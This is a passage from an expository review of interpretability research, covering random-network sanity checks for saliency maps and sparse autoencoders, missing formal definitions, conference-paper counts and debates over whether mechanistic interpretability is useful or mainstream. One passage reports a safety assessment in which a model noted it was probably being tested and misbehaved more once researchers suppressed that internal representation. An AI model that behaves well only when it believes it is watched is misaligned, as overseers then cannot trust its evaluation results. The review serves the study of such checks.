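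That second step matters because gradient methods still have their old weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some also react to changes in the input that don't affect the model. A real patch can show that the shortcut was wrong to pick out a component, but it won't find one the shortcut missed unless the researcher also patches some low-scoring components.

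So causal testing is a good defence here, though it was a weak one for activation patching. Mechanistic researchers took a tool they had originally defined themselves against and added a check that a saliency map alone doesn't provide.

### Tests on random networks

If a saliency map shows what a classifier has learned, then erasing what it has learned should change the map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing meaningful about the classes.

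Some methods passed, including plain gradient maps, which changed when the weights did. But maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the upper layers, even though this made the classifier's predictions useless. Those maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which software can do without a trained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, and randomised the weights in several ways. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random models, and compared them on the field's usual scores. One score measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The other,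 the auto-interpretability score, measures how readable its features are. A language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and the score depends on how well that description predicts which other texts will activate it.

In many settings, the random models' scores were similar to the trained models' scores. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so any readable features found in it weren't learned. The scores are probably similar because even a random network gives different words different activations. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and scores well, but it doesn't show how a trained model works. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

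A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), left the language model unchanged and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders produced features nearly as readable as those from fully trained ones. In one version, a fixed random rule determined when each feature became active, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 for readability. Some of the readable features in these experiments stood for abstract concepts, not just single words.

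The follow-up casts doubt on something different from what Heap and colleagues tested. Its language model was fully trained, so the model's activations did contain abstract information, and even a partly random autoencoder could pick up some of it. The concepts may therefore be real, but the result undermines the assumption that a readable feature shows that the autoencoder's training has found the network's own units.

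NLP researchers had encountered the same problem even earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, without careful experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The table compares the four sets of tests.

| Test | What the researchers randomised | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP studies of probes (2018–2019) | The representations of words or sentences | How much information a probe could extract | Random ones could do as well or better |
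| Adebayo and colleagues (2018) | An image classifier's weights, or its training labels | Saliency maps | Some methods' maps barely changed |
| Heap and colleagues (2025) | A language model's weights | Readability of features and accuracy of rebuilding | Similar scores in many settings |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) | Parts of the autoencoder | Readability of features | Scores nearly as high |

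Heap and colleagues published their test in January 2025, seven years after the saliency test but less than a year and a half after sparse autoencoders became popular for language models in the autumn of 2023. Their title echoes that of the 2018 paper, which suggests that they borrowed the idea knowingly.

Still, ignoring earlier work probably did the most harm here. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that people had taken readable features as proof that the autoencoders captured something real in the model. Researchers in two neighbouring fields already knew that random networks can produce plausible results, and the control is simple to run. That mechanistic researchers had different questions is a weak defence, because such a control is useful whatever the question.

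### Missing definitions on both sides

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the saliency test as a model for other researchers because it could have proved a claim wrong. They think such tests are too rare. Of the 617 conference papers they analysed, only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. About 20% stressed theory, but the theory usually dealt with side issues. Most of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but there are several tests for it that measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

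The lack of definitions affects both fields' best-known tools. LIME users have to decide how near an altered copy must be to the original input, and there is no theory of how that choice affects the explanation. People who train sparse autoencoders make an equally arbitrary choice about how few features may be active at once. The "concepts" that the features are supposed to capture have no agreed definition either. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the project by one of its leaders, Srinivas (2026) complains that after thousands of papers neither attribution nor sparse autoencoders have a single accepted definition or standard evaluation.

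The 11% figure, about 68 papers, covers both fields together and is better evidence about XAI than about mechanistic interpretability. Even if all 68 were among the 500 non-mechanistic papers, the share there would be under 14%. Among the roughly 117 mechanistic papers, the share could be anywhere from zero to 58%. The case against mechanistic work therefore depends on examples like sparse autoencoders. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say they aren't mainly criticising studies of model internals done for scientific understanding, so parts of the mechanistic literature fall outside their argument.

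In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 researchers and practitioners named 40 distinct explanation methods. Feature attribution came up 24 times, split among 16 techniques. More than half the respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. It is hard to see how they could when the researchers who developed a method haven't agreed on what it should do.

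Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that while deep learning was advancing by trial and error, ahead of theory, its researchers could at least see whether they were making progress, because their models' predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks. Srinivas would like interpretability to have something similar to ImageNet, the image classification contest that computer vision researchers long used to measure progress. The two fields could perhaps share such a benchmark for some purposes, like finding a flaw deliberately planted in a model. It would be harder to agree on one for explanations given to loan applicants, because the success of those explanations depends on what the applicants understand.

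## Whether mechanistic interpretability had become mainstream by 2025

By 2025 mechanistic interpretability was a small but normal topic at the main machine learning conferences. It wasn't a routine tool for people outside the field, and the citation indexes hardly covered it. Whether that makes it mainstream depends on the test:

- Does it hold a steady share of main-conference papers?
- Does its growth come from outside the founding groups?
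- Do conferences list it as a standing subject?
- Do people who don't specialise in it use its methods?
- Can readers find it in the citation indexes?

Those who think mechanistic interpretability had become mainstream by 2025 can point first to conferences, where interpretability makes up a growing share of accepted papers. Most of the growth seems to come from people without ties to the early groups, and reviewers treat the subject as ordinary machine learning. Sceptics can reply that researchers relabelled work they were already doing, that the share is small, and that few of the papers are in the indexes.

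### The share of conference papers

The largest count dates from 2026 and covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI (XAI); ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (meant to make models behave as intended), with 457. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

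The 657 papers make up 28% of the safety papers and about 1.2% of all accepted papers. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes interpretability made up 28% of safety papers every year.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Estimated interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 29 (0.4%) |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 104 (1.2%) |
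| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 210 (1.7%) |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 282 (2.4%) |

The assumption affects the trend more than the level. If interpretability had made up 40% of safety papers in 2024 and 25% in 2025, its share of all accepted papers would have fallen from 1.7% to 1.5% instead of rising. Under either assumption, that share would have been between 1% and 2% in both years.

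Researchers did much of the work counted in the 2026 row during 2025, because the deadline in ICLR's *Call for Papers* was 24 September 2025 and ICML's was 28 January 2026. The row leaves out NeurIPS, but the safety share has been similar at all three conferences, so including it would probably not change the percentage much.

"Interpretability" in this count only partly overlaps with mechanistic interpretability. It can include a probing study with no follow-up intervention, while a circuits paper that never mentions safety may have been classed as XAI or general capabilities. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 explainability papers at the same conferences in 2023 and 2024, but the classification has only 471 safety papers on all topics for those years. If both counts are right, at least 146 explainability papers were classified outside safety.

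The two counts nevertheless give similar totals for the relevant work. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed about 117 papers from those two years as mechanistic, or 0.8% of all papers accepted by the three conferences. The estimate in the table is 133 interpretability papers for the same period. The two sets may contain different papers, and both counts used a language model to classify them, so they may share errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found broadly similar trends at CVPR and ACL, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the three conferences.

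### Whether one or two per cent is too small

Mechanistic interpretability is far smaller than the dominant topics. Khanbayov and Kurban found that five conferences in 2025 had about 1,296 papers with the keyword "large language models" and about 2,101 on topics related to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. "Mechanistic interpretability" had 100, or 0.5% of that year's papers. Interpretability has also had no growth like that of diffusion models, which went from about 128 papers to 757 in a single year, 2023.

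Very few topics get that large, though, so the ones that do are a poor standard for what counts as mainstream. Named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, is a better comparison because it is a textbook subject in language processing. Khanbayov and Kurban found 183 papers on it at ACL from 2017 to 2025, about 1% of the conference's total. Neural machine translation, which they describe as once a defining line of research at ACL, had 262 papers, or 1.5%.

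Those shares are from a specialist conference and would be smaller at NeurIPS, and they rely on keyword counts, which miss papers. Still, they show that a topic can be thoroughly established with one paper in a hundred. The small share of mechanistic interpretability papers is therefore good evidence that the topic doesn't dominate machine learning, but it doesn't show that the topic isn't an established part of the field.

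### Relabelling

Relabelling is a more serious objection, because it could explain much of the 2025 jump in the keyword count. If the 117 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues identified were spread over the two years in proportion to the size of the conferences, about 67 date from 2024. If all 67 had carried the label, the 38% growth of the conferences alone would have raised the number to about 92 in 2025, close to the 100 that Khanbayov and Kurban found.

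A change of vocabulary could therefore, in principle, account for nearly all of the rise in the keyword's share. This is an extreme case, because it requires everyone doing such work in 2025 to have used the label. If only half did, there were about 200 mechanistic papers that year, and the field itself grew much faster than the conferences.

The 2026 classification should be less sensitive to vocabulary, since the model classified abstracts by subject instead of searching for a phrase. But researchers also change how they motivate their work, and an abstract that mentions deception or misuse is more likely to count as safety than one that presents the same experiment as a study of representations. Such changes probably explain some of the rise in safety papers from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, when large language models were coming to dominate the conferences.

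Researchers could measure how much the sentences about motivation affect the growth in the share by deleting them from a sample of abstracts, having the model classify the abstracts again and comparing the trends. Until someone does that, the size of the share is better established than its growth.

### Growth from outside the founding groups

The 2026 classification also included a full-text search of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16%. The share fell because the number of papers without a tie grew much faster, from four to 804.

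The search covered only organisations on the list, affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements, and the team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The definition of "outside" is a bigger source of uncertainty. An academic group that isn't on the list counts as outside even if it has studied the insides of networks for a decade, and its papers are not evidence that newcomers have taken up the subject.

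These figures also cover all safety research, and interpretability could depend more on the early groups than other topics do, because Anthropic and the MATS training programme have put so many people into it. But if about 282 of the 2026 papers were on interpretability, at least 130 or so of those had no tie to the early groups, even if every tied paper was about interpretability. Some tied papers must have been on other topics, since the same organisations also publish on red-teaming, oversight and much else. Most interpretability papers therefore probably came from outside these groups, though the 282 is itself an estimate.

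The companies look more important if one counts co-authors. MATS led the most safety papers, 48, and Google DeepMind led 42, but Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among the early funders, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy and only ten acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, the next largest philanthropic funder. Outsiders now write most safety papers, but many of the papers with ties to these early organizations depend on a few companies and one funder.

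MATS, by contrast, deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research in its winter 2025 group of about 80 fellows and made more room for evaluations, oversight and control. If interpretability had still depended mainly on its founders' training programmes, the cut would probably have slowed the field's growth a year later. The estimates for 2026 show no slowdown, although papers from earlier groups may still have been coming out.

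### Subject categories at conferences

ICLR listed interpretability as a topic before mechanistic interpretability had a name. Its call for papers for 2018, *Conference Track*, did not list interpretation. ICLR added "visualization or interpretation of learned representations" for the 2019 conference, whose papers were due in September 2018, 18 months before the first Circuits article. The same words are still in the calls for 2026 and in ICLR's call for 2027. None of the calls mentions mechanistic work.

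ICLR also asks authors to choose an area for their paper. In 2025 one of the 21 areas was "interpretability and explainable AI", so the conference grouped the two fields together. *Do I Know This Entity?*, a paper in that area, uses sparse autoencoders to study how a language model recognises whether it knows about a person or thing. Reviewers gave it an average of 9 out of 10, among the highest scores of roughly 11,500 submissions. A single paper can't show how reviewers treat the field in general, but evidently a sparse autoencoder paper could get a sympathetic reading outside a specialist workshop.

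The other two conferences give interpretability less space. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* lists it as an example under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", next to fairness and privacy. That category suits research on explaining decisions to people, but it is an odd place for a study of attention heads. ICML's 2026 call puts interpretability under "trustworthy machine learning", with robustness and safety. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* doesn't name it, so a paper on circuits would have to go under "deep learning", "language and multimodal language models" or perhaps "socio-technical aspects of AI".

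The 2026 NeurIPS list is explicitly open-ended, and the conference chose workshops on interpretability in the same year, so the list should not be read as a rejection. Organisers redraw these lists for practical reasons, such as matching papers with reviewers. Categories are the least informative of the five tests, because ICLR listed interpretability before the field existed and NeurIPS dropped it while the field was growing.

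### Use by people outside the field

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how completely a topic that began in safety can become mainstream. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, it "dissolved into mainstream ML", going from 25 arXiv papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. People who train chatbots now use it or its descendants without thinking of themselves as safety researchers.

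Mechanistic interpretability has had no such success. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, most of whom had used feature attribution. Their most common aims were to understand patterns in data (58.8%), increase trust (58.8%) and debug models (52.9%). A team that wants to know which inputs matter to a tabular model has little use for a circuit, and its model may not be a neural network. The survey asked people who already had experience with explanations, so use among developers in general must be lower still.

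Even widely used XAI tools have a limited effect on practice. About three quarters of the respondents said explanations had helped significantly or moderately, but 38.2% had trouble fitting them into their workflow, and 23.5% either didn't check whether an explanation matched the model or assumed that it did. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that people often generate explanations and then throw them away.

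Wider use of mechanistic methods is most likely to be found in the safety assessments that AI companies carry out before releasing a model. Anthropic's September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. During safety tests, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

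The model's answers alone couldn't have provided this result, which gives readers a reason to trust the other safety results a little less. It shows that interpretability methods can help decide whether a model is safe to release. But interpretability specialists ran the tests at the company that employs more of them than any other organisation, on a model whose activations outsiders can't read. The methods won't pass the test of non-specialist use until an ordinary evaluation team runs them without specialist help, much as a hospital team runs SHAP.

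### Citation indexes

Few researchers who rely on citation indexes would have come across mechanistic interpretability by 2025. Interest in the field appears limited in large part because databases and searches miss relevant papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute the limited interest to the expertise and effort needed to dissect a complex model, which may also be part of the reason.

Mechanistic interpretability's small share of Web of Science matters little to machine learning researchers, who follow NeurIPS. But a doctor or lawyer who wants to know how to look inside a model will probably start with an index and find mostly LIME and SHAP. Web of Science had 23 papers on mechanistic interpretability for 2024. The conference figures suggest that the number has grown since then, but even ten times as many would be less than an eighth of the index's XAI papers.

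### Verdicts by year

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady share of main-conference papers | Not yet: about 1%, after a sudden rise | Probably: between 1% and 2% | Yes: probably about 2% |
| Growth from outside the founding groups | Probably | Probably | Very likely |
| Standing subject category | Only for interpretability in general | Only for interpretability in general | The same, but NeurIPS no longer names it |
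| Use by non-specialists | No | No, though specialists used it in a model assessment | Little sign of it |
| Presence in citation indexes | Marginal | Probably marginal | Probably still small |

The share of papers and the origin of the growth matter most in judging whether mechanistic interpretability is part of mainstream machine learning research, and by 2025 both suggested that it was. In 2024 the sudden rise could still have seemed a passing fashion. If "mainstream" means that ordinary developers use the methods, mechanistic interpretability was not mainstream in 2025 and probably still isn't.

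The conclusion for 2025 would change if a manual check showed that most of the "interpretability" papers in the safety class did not concern the computations inside a model. The two language-model counts agree well enough to make that unlikely, but nobody seems to have checked a large sample by hand.

### Adoption without usefulness

The strongest doubts about mechanistic interpretability in 2025 were about its usefulness, and they came while the number of papers was rising quickly. A research topic can become established without being useful. Saliency maps, for example, spread widely before researchers noticed that some of them hardly depended on what the network had learned.

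In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading approach, after disappointing results. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique published two months later, cites a test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed.

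That baseline was a linear probe trained on the model's activations, an older way of looking inside the model that takes less compute, so the test didn't show that looking inside was pointless. The comparison also suits probes, because the task came with labelled examples of what to detect. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find things nobody thought to label, and a labelled detection task can't show whether they do. Still, people had hoped the features would be useful in this kind of practical task. DeepMind's team had good reason to want them to work, so its change of mind is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint would have been.

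### The critique in AI Frontiers

AI Frontiers goes much further and calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". It mainly argues that large AI models are complex systems with countless weak interactions between their parts, so researchers should expect to understand them at a higher level or not at all. It compares them to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule, and to human behaviour, which few psychologists explain neuron by neuron.

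A related argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can use has to fit into perhaps a paragraph. If a description that short captured what the model does, one could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The obvious reply is that an explanation doesn't have to replace the model. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they explained one answer in a few steps and left almost everything else about the model unexplained. That works for a question about a specific behaviour, but it doesn't answer the point about unusual cases, because a researcher has to know which behaviour to examine. If AI Frontiers is right about compression, the account of a whole system that Kästner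 and Crook want is most at risk.

AI Frontiers also compares models with people, who often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers who have a model's weights can record every neuron, change a few and run the model again under identical conditions, which nobody can do with a driver's brain. These experiments can test whether there is a tidy reason for a model's behavior, though there may not be one.

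Then there is the track record. AI Frontiers counts "more than a decade" of disappointing research, starting with attempts from 2015 to visualise what makes a neuron respond, and including saliency maps. By most definitions saliency maps belong to explainable AI. Without them the record is shorter, but two of the remaining cases are hard to dismiss:

- In 2021 researchers found what looked like a clear pattern in the sentences that most excited one neuron in the language model BERT. With a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron seemed to stand for something else.
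- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, the components they had identified did less well, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

The BERT case is a reason to distrust labels for single neurons, a problem that helped lead researchers to features. The Chinchilla case is more worrying because it concerns a causal account of a large model. Software has since taken over much of the manual work, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the newer attribution graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts. Researchers can deliberately change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, or find signs that a model is treating a situation as a possible test, so "roughly nonexistent" is too strong a description of the field. A fairer description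 is that it has produced many convincing demonstrations but few tools that beat simpler ones at practical tasks.

The AI Frontiers article recommends representation engineering as an alternative. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that represent a concept such as honesty, then steers the model by strengthening or weakening them. The article's author works on this method and so isn't a neutral judge. Because representation engineering reads and changes activations, it counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense, and many people would count the steering under the narrow sense too. Following the article's advice would move people from circuits to representations but wouldn't necessarily shrink the field.

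### Pragmatic and ambitious approaches

By the end of 2025, interpretability researchers were openly divided over the field's aims. At NeurIPS that December, Google's interpretability team said it was turning to practical methods with a measurable effect, while OpenAI's interpretability lead argued for deeper reverse engineering to understand networks fully, according to Particle.news' *NeurIPS 2025 Ends With Record Attendance, Deep Split on Interpretability*. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop around this debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches.

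Pragmatists start from a problem, such as detecting when a model is lying, and use whatever solves it. If a probe or a well-chosen question to the model works better than a sparse autoencoder, they use that. This protects them against the field's past mistake of taking a readable feature as proof of understanding. The drawback is that this approach rewards methods for problems people can already describe and score, while a model might fail in a way that nobody thought to build a test for.

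Ambitious researchers accept slow progress because a fairly complete account of a network would cover such failures too. They can point to biology, where decades of basic research came before most useful medicine. But they have to explain how they would know if the programme weren't working, and so far it has no agreed measure of how much of a network anyone understands. The compression argument also challenges them directly, while pragmatists can mostly ignore it.

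The field can keep its place at conferences even if the two groups disagree, because conferences accept both kinds of paper. The pragmatic approach looks more promising for use outside the field, because an evaluation team will adopt a probe that takes little compute long before it adopts a circuit diagram. Such adoption may be hard to see in paper counts, because engineers who put a probe into a monitoring system don't usually write a paper about it and may not call it mechanistic interpretability.
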